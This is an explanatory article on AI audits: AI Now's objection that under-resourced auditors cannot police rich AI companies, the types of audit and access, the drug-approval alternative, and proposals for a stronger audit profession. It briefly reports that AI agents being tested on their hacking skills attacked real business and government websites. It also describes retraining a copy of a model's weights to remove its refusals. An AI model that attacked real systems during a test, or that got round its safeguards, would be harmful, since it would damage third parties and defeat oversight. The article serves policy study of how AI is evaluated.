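# Can under-resourced auditors police large AI companies? The objection to third-party audits as a basis for AI regulation

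## What an AI audit is and who carries it out

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it, against a stated claim, standard or law. Since the early 2020s, legislators in Europe and the United States have turned to such audits to regulate a technology that is hard to judge from the outside. Usually, a developer opens its systems or records to an outside auditor, which reports its findings. Critics object that this leaves poorly funded outsiders to police companies worth billions of dollars. The best-known statement of this objection is a 2023 report by the AI Now Institute, an American research group. Supporters of audits have proposed in response a stronger audit profession, government-licensed private verifiers, and examiners who stay permanently inside the companies. How well these proposals answer the objection depends a lot on the kind of audit and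 auditor.

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Washington nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, complains that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to make it misbehave) interchangeably. "Auditing" usually implies some independence from the developer, but an "evaluation" can involve nearly the same techniques. Bogen advises asking what the exercise is for. If the aim of red-teaming is to discover harms nobody has thought of, the developer needs a wide range of testers working with few restrictions. A few specialists following a fixed protocol will probably do better if the aim is to test one particular safeguard. Likewise, an auditor who certifies that a company has a risk-management system needs different tools from one who gathers facts for a discrimination suit.

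### What an auditor examines

Some audits examine the behaviour of a model, the trained program underneath a product such as a chatbot. The auditor gives the model questions or tasks and records what it does. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the companies that build the most capable models, describes two stages of such testing: capability assessments, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, and mitigation assessments, which test whether the safeguards against it work. The companies' own teams normally do both, and outsiders may confirm or supplement the results.

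A model that behaves well in a laboratory can still do harm in use, depending on who uses it and on whom. So other auditors study deployed systems and their effects. Journalists at ProPublica did this in 2016 with software that predicts who will commit crimes, and academics have done it with the facial recognition that London's police use. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tested an audit framework on a tool that helps a public agency allocate resources. They report early evidence that the framework finds problems specific to the system being audited, which a general benchmark would probably miss.

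The last option is to audit the company. The auditor reads policies and test records, interviews staff, and checks whether the developer does what it has promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers this kind of audit, applied to the safety and security practices of the leading AI companies. British regulators have used the term "governance audit" for a related exercise, in which a company must document how it designs, develops and oversees its algorithms. AI Now had doubts about audits but thought this kind might be more promising than technical testing, because it reveals a firm's incentives.

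A good result on one of these examinations doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A company can follow its own safety procedures exactly and still release a dangerous model if the procedures are poor. A model can also pass every test at a company whose managers would have released it even if it had failed. People can easily forget this when a developer announces that an outside body has "audited" its AI.

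### First, second and third parties

AI Now's report sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the company, using a scheme it credits to the researchers Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. In a first-party audit, a team inside the company reviews the company's own tools. In a second-party audit, the company contracts a vendor to do the work. AI Now puts the big consultancies PwC and Deloitte in this category, along with a growing number of small firms, some of them nonprofits, that specialise in one type of audit or one industry. A third-party audit comes from someone with no contract with the company, such as a journalist or an independent researcher.

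Legislators have not kept to this usage. Illinois will require large developers to retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", according to the statute as quoted in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). In California, a state-recognized verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the verdict (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, nevertheless refers to "independent, third-party assessments" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under AI Now's definitions, an audit that a developer pays for in either state is a second-party audit.

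Calling auditors independent when the company they audit pays them is not necessarily deceptive. Companies have long paid the accountants who audit their books, and most people call those accountants independent. But using the same term for paid contractors and outside researchers makes it easy to apply evidence about one group to the other. AI Now credits journalists and academics with audits that were "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy" about harms from AI. Those auditors had no client to please, so we can infer little from their record about how a contractor will behave. Similarly, the claim that auditors have no money may be fair for a university research group, but it does not fit Deloitte.

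"Third-party audit" now usually means any examination by an outside body, so it helps to ask who hired the auditor in each case. Bogen suggests also asking who decides which systems are reviewed, what questions are asked about them, and whether the findings are made public. The answers place an audit on a scale of independence. Self-assessment is low on the scale, though it benefits from privileged access and leaves a paper trail for others to check later. Verification by a credible and "reasonably disinterested" outsider falls in the middle. Bogen reserves the top for people who face no constraint on what they investigate or how they describe what they find. An auditor under contract can therefore be more or less independent depending on the contract's terms, which the label "third-party" does not reveal.

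### The two groups of outside auditor

The wide label joins two groups of people whose troubles are nearly opposite.

The first group consists of outsiders whom the company does not pay: journalists, academics and civil-society organisations. They choose what to audit and publish what they like. They lack money and much of what it buys, including staff time and the computing power to run large numbers of tests. They also mostly work without the company's cooperation, using only what a member of the public could see.

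Developers also engage auditors themselves. Some of these are accountancies and consultancies, and some come from cybersecurity, such as Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive discusses who audits the AI auditors in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Others are specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, small organisations that mainly test advanced models. A contract gives the auditor access and usually a fee, but also a reason to keep the client happy.

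The specialist evaluators fit the division least well, because an evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and will need it again for the next one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has worked on auditor bills, told Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, that evaluators admit to being careful because "we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and the evaluators are unnamed, but the incentive is clear without it. Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the field, adds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that some donors have stakes in the AI industry and that staff move between evaluators and developers. So an evaluator may have both problems at once, with a far smaller budget than the developer and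 a need for its goodwill.

### How much the auditor can see

An auditor's findings also depend on how much access the developer gives. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot will never help anyone make a nerve agent, and an auditor wants to check.

With black-box access, the auditor can only type requests and read the replies, as a customer would. Programmers do this through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. If the auditor asks for the recipe in a thousand different ways and the chatbot refuses each time, the auditor learns that those thousand wordings fail, but another might still work. The auditor also can't tell from the refusals whether the model is able to produce the recipe.

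White-box access gives an auditor access to a model's inner workings, especially its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. The auditor can then retrain a copy to stop refusing requests and test what information it can provide. If the copy produces a usable recipe, only the original model's refusals protect the public, and a thief who stole the weights could remove them too.

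An auditor with access like an employee's can also read the company's internal test results and messages. For example, the company's own staff may have got the recipe out of the chatbot months ago and written a memo about it, which outside testing would not uncover.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argues in comments on draft European rules that access to weights and infrastructure matters most for risks that testers cannot detect through an API alone. It welcomes a draft that would give official evaluations every level of access that a company's own employees have. How much access is enough depends on what is being audited. An auditor studying the effects of a hiring tool may need records of who applied and who got the job but not the weights, while one examining a company's procedures needs documents and people. Access also does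 not guarantee a useful result, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A research group that receives a model's weights but cannot afford the computers to run them gains little from them.

### What a regulation needs besides an audit

An audit is only a report. For it to work as regulation, someone has to set the standard, examine the company or its system against that standard, publish the result, and punish a failure. Different people can do these jobs, and it matters a good deal who does which.

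Under the new Illinois law, a developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, on topics that the statute prescribes, and hires an outside auditor to examine whether it has complied. The developer then publishes the auditor's report, with redactions, and the state's attorney general can sue for penalties (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as a check that companies comply with "their own standards". The developer therefore helps to set the standard, choose the auditor and publish the report, and the state has full control only over punishment.

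AI Now cites with approval a case in which Australia's competition regulator examined the algorithm of the travel website Trivago. The regulator, a public body, asked only whether the company had broken an existing rule, and it took the company to court. At the other extreme, ProPublica's reporters could investigate crime-prediction software and publish their findings, but they had no legal standard to apply and no power to punish. They had to hope that embarrassment, or an official who read the story, would lead to action.

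A weakness at any one of these points can undermine the others. If the standard is vague, the examiner ends up setting it. AI Now reports that European audit rules for online platforms lacked "specific parameters and audit methodology", so Deloitte proposed to apply its own methods. If nobody publishes the findings, customers and legislators learn nothing from them. If nobody can punish the company, it can carry on as before after a bad report. Bogen observes that nearly all the goals people set for audits assume that institutions will be motivated to reduce the risks an audit finds, but people disagree sharply about what would motivate them.

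### Audits as a foundation, or as one tool

The debate is over how much regulation should rely on audits; nobody in it wants to forbid them. AI Now complained in 2023 that audits, together with impact assessments and rules on access to data, were becoming "the primary means" of dealing with harm from AI. Audits are the foundation of regulation, in this sense, when the public's protection depends on them. Under such a system, the law mainly requires a company to undergo an audit, and the authorities learn of a danger mainly if the auditor finds it.

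In Bogen's view, audits can instead be one tool among several, alongside bright-line rules (plain prohibitions whose breach anyone can see), government inspectors, whistleblower protection and liability in court. No single set of actors or degree of independence can serve every purpose, and Bogen wants "a constellation of efforts" ranging from research to enforcement.

One can tell the two apart by asking who else might catch something the auditor misses. The European think tank interface makes a comparison that advocates of audits like, asking why general-purpose AI models should escape third-party assessment when syringes and boilers must undergo it. This is a good argument for having auditors. But a boiler inspector applies safety requirements that other people wrote, and the maker is not allowed to sell a boiler that fails them. A government that copied only the inspection, without the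 rest of this system, would have something much weaker, however competent its inspectors were.

This is also why the auditor's resources matter more under some schemes than under others. A weak auditor's mistakes may do limited damage if regulators and courts back it up, but they can do great damage if nobody does. In that case, a clean report may make things worse by reassuring people who would otherwise have kept asking questions. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

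### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026, Johnson reports, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills carried out real attacks on business and government websites, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to evaluation by outside auditors. Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors within about two months of each other. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation, and more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for evaluators. The supply of independent auditors had not kept up with this demand. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) still described claims about the safety of AI systems as resting entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they chose.

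## The objection: audits leave the policing to those with the fewest resources

In the spring of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, was working on a plan to regulate AI. On 12 May *Fast Company* reported that Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, was disappointed by how heavily the plan seemed to rely on interventions like AI audits. Such measures leave oversight of some of the world's richest companies to outsiders who will "inevitably be under-resourced", according to the passage reprinted on the institute's website. Myers West called this "a fairly weak foundation from which to build from".

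The reporter quotes her directly only on the foundation and paraphrases the rest, so it would be unfair to hold her to the word "inevitably". But AI Now's report *Algorithmic Accountability* made much the same complaint that year, arguing that audits place the main burden "on those with the fewest resources".

The report responded to several new laws and proposals. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, had come into force in 2022, and several of its provisions required audits. In the US Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, to introduce impact assessments for automated decisions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's main standards body, had just endorsed independent audits in a voluntary framework for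 managing AI risks.

AI Now was suspicious of how readily the industry embraced audits. Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and others had publicised their own audit tools. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing in 2022 that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and supported voluntary frameworks like NIST's. AI Now concluded that companies could treat audits as "a cost of doing business" and change nothing else. Companies could also drop their internal checks whenever they liked. Twitter eliminated its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk's takeover, and Microsoft laid off its whole AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

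Industry support for audits is weak evidence against them, since companies sometimes support a rule because it is sensible. The critics need an argument that audits would work badly regardless of who supports them.

### The argument step by step

AI Now makes this argument in pieces across the report. Put in order, it looks like this:

1. AI developers have far more money, staff, computing power, information and legal help than the people who audit them.
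2. The quality of an audit depends on how much of these things the auditor has.
3. Auditors will stay poor compared with developers.
4. If regulation rests on audits, it can hold companies to account only as well as the auditors can.
5. Effort that legislators and campaigners put into audits is effort they don't put into stronger rules.
6. Therefore, regulation that rests on audits will hold companies to account badly, and will make better regulation less likely.

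Nobody in the debate seriously denies that developers are richer than auditors. Myers West (2026) told the Senate banking committee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first three months of 2026, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. These figures overstate the gap that matters in an audit, because data centres don't help a company resist an auditor. But a company that spends on this scale can afford all the lawyers it needs.

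Good audits take resources, because auditors have to pay for staff and computing time. They also require permission to look inside the company, which money doesn't buy. An auditor with a legal right to see the company's documents may learn a lot on a small budget. Supporters of permanent examiners argue that an examiner with a desk at the company and an employee's access needs fewer resources of their own.

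AI Now describes the researchers of 2023, who in its view were nothing like the "robust and well-resourced body" that lawmakers had in mind. That doesn't really show that auditors must stay poor. Supporters of a stronger audit profession, and of licensed private verifiers, reply that auditors are poor because hardly anyone has to hire them, and that they will have more money if the law makes every large developer hire one.

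Critics can reply that auditors are badly placed to police developers whether they rely on grants, which leave them poor, or on developers' fees, which make them dependent on the companies they audit. This stronger version of the objection would still apply if auditors were well funded. The argument would then be about whether an auditor can take a developer's money and still give that developer a bad report.

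Accountability also doesn't depend entirely on the auditor's strength. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits only produce information, which other people have to understand and use to hold a company accountable. An auditor with few resources may miss dangers, but if it finds even one serious fault, a prosecutor with a large staff can take over. The plans for licensed verifiers and for government examiners both try to back whoever does the examining with the state's power.

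The claim that audits draw effort away from stronger rules doesn't depend on how well funded auditors are. AI Now complains that "disproportionate energy" was going into audits in 2023, and quotes a paper by Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald to explain why this is harmful. People who spend their time checking whether a system works properly tend not to ask whether its use would be just "even if a system executes its task perfectly". This is a plausible account of how audits might displace stronger rules, but it isn't evidence that they did. Defenders of audits say that audits lead to stronger rules by exposing problems.

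### No agreed standard of harm

AI Now also expects poor audits for reasons other than budgets. One is that nobody has settled what an AI auditor should look for. The Digital Services Act requires companies to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", a broad phrase. AI Now grants that this breadth would let an ambitious auditor investigate almost anything. But it also lets whoever carries out the audit stick to the issues that least threaten their own interests, and AI Now thinks most audits will turn into box-ticking.

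A vague standard probably hurts a weak auditor more than a strong one. If the law mentions only "systemic risks", the auditor has to spend part of its budget arguing about definitions with a company that can afford to argue for longer. With a law that specifies exactly what a company must not do, the auditor can spend the whole budget on finding out whether the company did it.

Bias tests are the most developed kind of audit, but AI Now considers them the most obviously deficient. They usually measure whether an algorithm treats groups equally in laboratory-like conditions, which reveals little about what happens when an employer or a police force uses it on people who can't refuse. NIST acknowledged the problem in 2022, and in its framework it asks developers to consider the social setting in which people will use a system. But the framework is voluntary, and AI Now sees no reason why a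 developer would follow it if the conclusions would hurt the business.

AI Now's strongest support on this point comes from Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first firms to audit algorithms. According to AI Now, O'Neil said she would never take on auditing Facebook. Her own wording in *Facebook’s Algorithms Are Too Big to Fix*, an October 2021 Bloomberg column, is slightly different: she says she would never take on the job of "fixing" Facebook's algorithm, and explains why by describing how she works.

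O'Neil begins an audit by listing the people an algorithm affects. For an algorithm that grades exams, these might be students, teachers and schools, divided by race, gender and income, which usually makes 10 or 12 groups. She then designs statistical tests to see whether the algorithm treats any of them unfairly. For Facebook's news feed, the list never ends. O'Neil can't imagine an auditor in 2016 foreseeing that Facebook would become a tool for genocide in Myanmar and knowing to test for its effects on the country's Muslim minority.

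O'Neil's objection differs from the one about resources, because a larger budget would not have made her think of Myanmar. In one way, her objection supports AI Now's case more strongly, since better funding for auditors would not answer it. The difficulty also seems to apply to general-purpose AI models, which people use for purposes that the developers never planned.

But O'Neil still recommends narrow audits, with a public body choosing the questions. In *Testimony for “Social Media Platforms and the Amplification of Domestic Extremism”* (2021), given to a Senate committee three weeks after the column, she proposed choosing particular groups and harms and demanding evidence from the companies that their products don't cause those harms to those groups. In the column, she suggested that the FTC could list outcomes it wants to prevent, such as self-harm among teenage girls, and order Facebook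 to hand over the data needed to test for a connection. Her approach is close to what AI Now itself admires in investigations by regulators, who have a clear standard to apply and can also take testimony from executives.

The lack of standards is an awkward argument for AI Now because the industry can use it too. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, opposed the Illinois audit bill, arguing that there are "no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methodologies" for the safety of frontier models. It also objected that companies would face penalties of up to $3 million under terms that neither they nor their auditors could interpret. AI Now wants clear prohibitions instead of vague audits, while NetChoice wanted the audit requirement dropped. NetChoice's opposition also counts against the idea that audits suit the industry, since companies may object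 to compulsory audits with fines even though voluntary ones evidently suit them.

Illinois passed the bill anyway. The law gives auditors a definite standard to check, but that standard is the safety framework each developer writes for itself. AI Now's complaint about auditors who choose the least threatening issues applies at least as well to companies that choose them when writing their frameworks.

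### The company decides who gets the data

In August 2021, Facebook (now Meta) disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, who had been studying political advertising and the spread of misinformation on the platform. The company defended its decision in a post titled "Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy". AI Now cites this case and Twitter's decision in early 2023 to curb researchers' access to show that companies act as gatekeepers over research about themselves.

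Facebook could have closed the Ad Observatory's accounts even if the project had been ten times richer, because the researchers had no legal right to be on the platform. A legislature can create such a right, and by 2023 several were trying to. AI Now replies that the drafts left companies many ways to keep people out. The Digital Services Act opens data to "vetted" researchers, who must belong to an academic institution and prove their expertise, among other conditions. Investigative journalists and campaign groups could easily fail to qualify. Under the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in the United States, a company could object that a project was infeasible or too burdensome. Where a company may review research before publication, it can claim that the findings contain trade secrets.

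When a company denies researchers access to data, they sometimes collect it by scraping, which means using software to copy what a website shows its users. As of 2023, American courts had not settled whether this breaks the federal law against hacking. A large company can bear that uncertainty more easily than a graduate student can. AI Now wants legal protection for researchers who scrape in good faith, and it supports access to data in general, but it objects to laws that substitute access for other duties. Under such laws, the company only has to provide access, and researchers have to find the harm.

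The Ad Observatory case is most relevant to outsiders whom the company neither invited nor paid, because an auditor under contract has access through the contract, at least until it ends. But the case also shows why evaluators of unreleased AI models, who need the developer's permission for each new test, might be careful about what they say.

### The burden on the people harmed

Reformers often respond to the failures of technical audits by proposing to involve the people a system affects. A tenant rejected by a screening algorithm may know things about it that no engineer would think to test. AI Now accepts that this is attractive but worries about who does the work. If an audit relies on tenants to describe the harm, attend the meetings and comment on the drafts, some of the work of supervising the company falls on the people it injured, who have even less money and time than academic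 researchers.

The tenants may also get little in return. AI Now warns that people can confuse participation in an audit with democratic control over the technology. The tenants have only an advisory role, yet the company can argue that their involvement makes its product trustworthy and further regulation unnecessary.

Participants could be paid, and AI Now does call for "adequate resourcing" of research that communities run themselves. The objection therefore applies to unpaid participation in a procedure that someone else controls, not to a well-funded tenants' association that hires its own expert.

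### What the critics want instead

Even if audits are a weak basis for regulation, a legislator with no better option should perhaps use them anyway. Critics therefore need to offer an alternative that doesn't have the same weakness.

AI Now, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the campaign group Accountable Tech published the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* in August 2023, just before the hacker conference DEF CON. Its three principles are to enforce existing laws vigorously, adopt bright-line rules, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful.

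Existing law already covers a good deal. A landlord whose algorithm discriminates by race is breaking the Fair Housing Act, even if there is no law about AI. The framework also cites the FTC's practice of forcing companies to delete algorithms trained on data they should not have had, which a company may mind much more than a fine.

Some of the proposed bright-line rules would ban certain uses of AI, including predictive policing, social scoring, emotion recognition, facial recognition in public spaces, and hiring or firing without human involvement. Others would change the structure of the industry, for instance by barring the companies that dominate cloud computing from owning large commercial AI businesses. Myers West told *Fast Company* that such rules have a good record, citing local bans on facial recognition.

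Bright-line rules address the resource problem because a breach should be easy to detect. The rule about cloud companies is the clearest case, since anyone who can read a company's filings can find out whether it owns an AI business. But not all the proposed rules are this clear. The framework would also forbid companies to collect sensitive data beyond what is "strictly necessary" to provide the service a person asked for. Deciding what is strictly necessary for a complicated service takes expertise and access to the company's systems, and the company will have its own view. An investigator enforcing that rule would face many of the same difficulties as an auditor.

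The demand for proof is the most ambitious part of the framework, and it is modeled on drug approval. A pharmaceutical company screens thousands of compounds to find a few candidates. It tests these on animals, documents the results, and applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test them on people. The company then runs three phases of clinical trials and applies to sell the drug. The FDA's reviewers decide whether it is safe and effective for its intended use. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, and the company must keep monitoring a drug after it is approved.

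Audits and pre-market approval differ in what happens when the evidence is poor. If a company sells software for sorting job applications and nobody has the means to establish whether it discriminates, an auditor reports no clear sign of discrimination, and the software stays on sale. A regulator with the FDA's powers would tell the company that its evidence is inadequate and keep the software off the market until the company paid for better tests. Audits therefore leave the public to bear the risk when auditors lack resources, while approval gives the company a reason to fund the missing tests itself.

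The framework still includes auditors. After a system's release, it would require yearly assessments of the effects on civil rights and privacy, with independent audits by third parties who have "full API and data access". It rejects schemes that "rely primarily on auditing", particularly when the auditors are the company's own staff or contractors. People who cite AI Now as an opponent of audits in general are therefore mistaken.

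### A regulator needs staff too

An approval agency would still have to evaluate the company's proof. The company designs the tests, runs them and writes them up, and it can afford more specialists than the agency. The framework criticizes reliance on "under-resourced enforcement agencies" to prove harm. Evaluating the company's proof would be easier than proving harm, but if the agency couldn't tell a good test from a bad one, its approval would be no more reliable than a weak auditor's report.

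AI Now examined the comparison seriously a year later in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), after bringing together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to discuss it. To AI Now's credit, the report contains much of the evidence one would want to argue against the drug-approval model.

The FDA has a far larger budget than any AI regulator. It had $7.2 billion in 2024. The FTC, which has done most of the AI regulation in the United States, had $430 million in 2023, about a seventeenth as much, for all its work on consumer protection and competition. The FDA also oversees food, cosmetics and medical devices, so only part of its money goes to regulating drugs. Even so, a government that wanted an equivalent for AI would need a very large sum.

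Fees from the companies it regulates pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work, by one 2022 estimate. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and regularly reports to companies on how it used their money and whether it met its deadlines. AI Now thinks that this "significantly weakens the agency's power". The FDA, the best-known example of the critics' alternative, therefore closed its resource gap much as supporters of paid auditors recommend, and ran into the problem that critics predict for those auditors.

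Staffing is another route to capture, because agencies need people who know the industry, and the industry pays them better. As FDA commissioner, Scott Gottlieb promoted the development of biosimilars, near-copies of biological medicines. Within four months of announcing his resignation, he joined the board of Pfizer, a leading maker of them. An AI agency would probably also depend on companies whose products it tests, because testing AI systems takes a great deal of computing power and the main American suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

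Drug approval is also a poor fit for the AI systems that worry people most. AI Now thinks this approach works best for a particular application, such as a tool for detecting a disease, because a regulator can ask whether the tool does that job safely. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so nobody can test them all. O'Neil had essentially the same trouble with Facebook. AI Now suggests that the rules for systemic risk in finance might be a better guide. The critics' favourite analogy is therefore weakest for frontier developers, the companies to which the audit laws of 2026 apply.

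Unlike an auditor, the FDA has a veto. A pharmaceutical company can't market a drug without the agency's approval, and it will need approval for its next drug too, so it has a strong reason to answer questions fully. AI companies face nothing similar. According to AI Now, the fines they risk "often amount to a budget line". The FDA's power falls sharply once a drug is on sale, when it has to rely on recalls and penalties, and most enforcement against AI companies begins at that same stage, after the product is on the market.

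The FDA's veto has also made the drug industry produce knowledge. AI Now borrows this argument from the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who says we didn't know much about how drugs worked until the agency gave companies a reason to find out. Doctors and insurers can then use the results, and can refuse a drug that the FDA has approved too easily. A regulator with this much help doesn't need as much money as the companies it regulates. But the help took decades to develop, and AI Now admits that little like it exists for AI.

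Companies and their allies in Congress also push agencies with veto power to speed up slow reviews. AI Now describes how the 21st Century Cures Act created quicker routes that sometimes replace full clinical trials with observational studies. An understaffed AI agency could expect the same pressure. A regulator with broad discretion is also easier to challenge in court since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous laws. This is some reason to prefer bright-line rules that Congress writes itself, since they leave less to interpret.

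On balance, an approval scheme reduces the resource problem without removing it. It shifts the cost of testing to the company, which also bears the consequences when the evidence is thin. But the scheme needs either a large and lasting supply of public money or industry fees, which risk regulatory capture. AI Now didn't endorse a new agency, and many participants in its discussions answered "No, at least not in that exact form" when asked whether AI needs an FDA.

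In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also made this comparison, writing that the regulation of aircraft, cars and drugs should serve as a model for AI, as Huamani reported in *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*. President Trump had just signed an order that set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. This is a step towards checking before sale, but the vetting covers only national security and is much shorter than the three phases of clinical trials for drugs.

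### What AI Now has said since

About a year after Myers West's remark, Schumer's effort ended in a roadmap for legislation. Kak and Myers West, who by then led AI Now together, replied that the country needed "stronger rules that put the onus on companies" to show that products are safe before release.

AI Now has since turned most of its attention from audits to the power of the industry. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) complain of "blinkered questions" about whether a particular AI system is good or bad. They would rather ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society. This goes further than the 2023 argument, because an audit assesses whether an AI system is good or bad in some respect. On this view, even a well-funded and fearless auditor would be working on the wrong question.

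AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, a commentary from the same period, warns that weak regulation can be as harmful as none because it serves "to legitimize the AI industry's behavior". It criticizes a possible federal law that would require some basic disclosures and stop the states from requiring more. The version in Tech Policy Press links this danger to a transparency proposal by Amodei. Its proposed remedies include bright-line rules, testing before and during use, limits on data collection, and antitrust enforcement. It does not list audits, although someone would have to carry out or check the testing.

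This suggests that AI Now would probably object to a law that checks developers against their own promises, but its leaders have mostly spoken about other things in 2026. According to a *Guardian* article that AI Now excerpts, Myers West said in April that an OpenAI policy paper had "a lot of the sounds of wanting more regulatory oversight" while the industry lobbied successfully for deregulation. In June she testified to the Senate about the debts that companies are running up to build data centres, and asked Congress and the financial regulators to supervise them. AI Now has not rejected technical scrutiny as such. According to its *Press* page, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, told *WIRED* in November about the "rigorous standards, techniques, and methods" that the established field of risk assessment already has.

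Others have continued to criticize audits, but more mildly. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned in September 2026 that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. Bogen, who formerly led responsible AI work at Meta, argued in November that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, and pressed for audits that can change how companies behave, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Myers West wanted legislators to base regulation on something other than audits, whereas Bogen would keep the auditors and try to make companies act on what they find.

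## The case for building a stronger audit profession

Many supporters of AI audits accept that today's auditors are weak but think they can become stronger. Accountants, nursing-home inspectors and the laboratories that test children's toys also examine organisations that may have something to hide. They can do this because laws and professional bodies give them powers and training that AI auditors mostly lack. On this view, AI Now is wrong to treat the weaknesses of a young profession as permanent.

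### What other industries do

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 audit schemes, mostly American ones outside the technology industry. It covers who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, whether anyone accredits them, and what happens after the report. Ten are third-party audits in the broad sense. In six of these, including organic food labels and company accounts, the audited business picks and pays a private auditor, an arrangement AI Now would call a second-party audit. In the other four, including nursing homes and clinical trials, a public agency inspects.

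All 13 schemes give the auditor some access to confidential information. In every third-party scheme where the business picks its own auditor, the auditor needs accreditation. AI auditors in 2022 had no comparable accreditation and usually had only the access the company allowed. Raji and colleagues warn that if the company also sets the scope and little has to happen afterwards, the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company does on itself.

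Raji and colleagues consider limited access the biggest weakness of AI audits. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired Cathy O'Neil's firm ORCAA to audit it. The auditors reviewed HireVue's documents on just one of its assessments and did not test its data or models independently. Companies often say fuller access would expose their trade secrets, but the other industries in the researchers' survey have found ways to provide it. NIST, for example, tests facial recognition models through a custom interface that protects the makers' designs. Raji and colleagues would open this kind of access to vetted campaign groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics.

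Auditors need competence as well as access. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial then found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues therefore want training, common standards and accreditation for AI auditors. They prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, because licensing tends to reduce the number of people offering a service and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed.

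Auditors also need oversight. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while paying Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies, and one study found that its inspections improved audits by driving weaker firms out of the market. A similar board for AI could set standards, discipline auditors, and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. It might also choose the auditors or pay them from a central fund.

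Raji and colleagues want a public body to register every audit in a database, with at least a summary available to the public or to people who apply for access. A company could then no longer use a confidentiality agreement to hide a bad result. They suggest limits on what the registry discloses, and point out that the PCAOB keeps some defects private if the audit firm fixes them within 12 months. They also want repeated audits. Facebook said it would stop discriminating in its job and housing advertisements, and only later audits revealed that it hadn't.

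Another of their proposals would stretch auditors' budgets, which would still be small. The United States could set up a national system for reporting harms from algorithms, like the FDA's database of drug side effects, and auditors could begin with the products that attract complaints. This partly answers O'Neil's difficulty with Facebook, since auditors would not have to think of every possible victim in advance. Complaints about nursing homes do predict how the homes perform at later inspections. However, people in poor and minority neighbourhoods complain less to city hotlines about the state of their streets, so an auditor who follows complaints may neglect the people with the worst problems. Complaints also arrive after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

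This evidence comes from many fields, and Raji and colleagues admit that it is selective. They add that the reforms may work only in combination, because access may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent. Another difficulty is that nearly all the schemes they surveyed have specific standards. An inspector of organic farms, for example, applies a federal rule about what "organic" means. Raji and colleagues advise AI auditors to use the precise standards in existing law, such as by asking whether an advertising platform violates the Fair Housing Act rather than whether it is biased. This is good advice where such a law exists, but few laws of this kind cover how dangerous a frontier model may be.

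### Auditing a whole frontier developer

Brundage and colleagues apply many of the same ideas to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Their 2026 paper is much more detailed than *Outsider Oversight*. Its many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who would be obvious candidates for the work it proposes. Not every author endorses every claim, and none signed on behalf of their employer.

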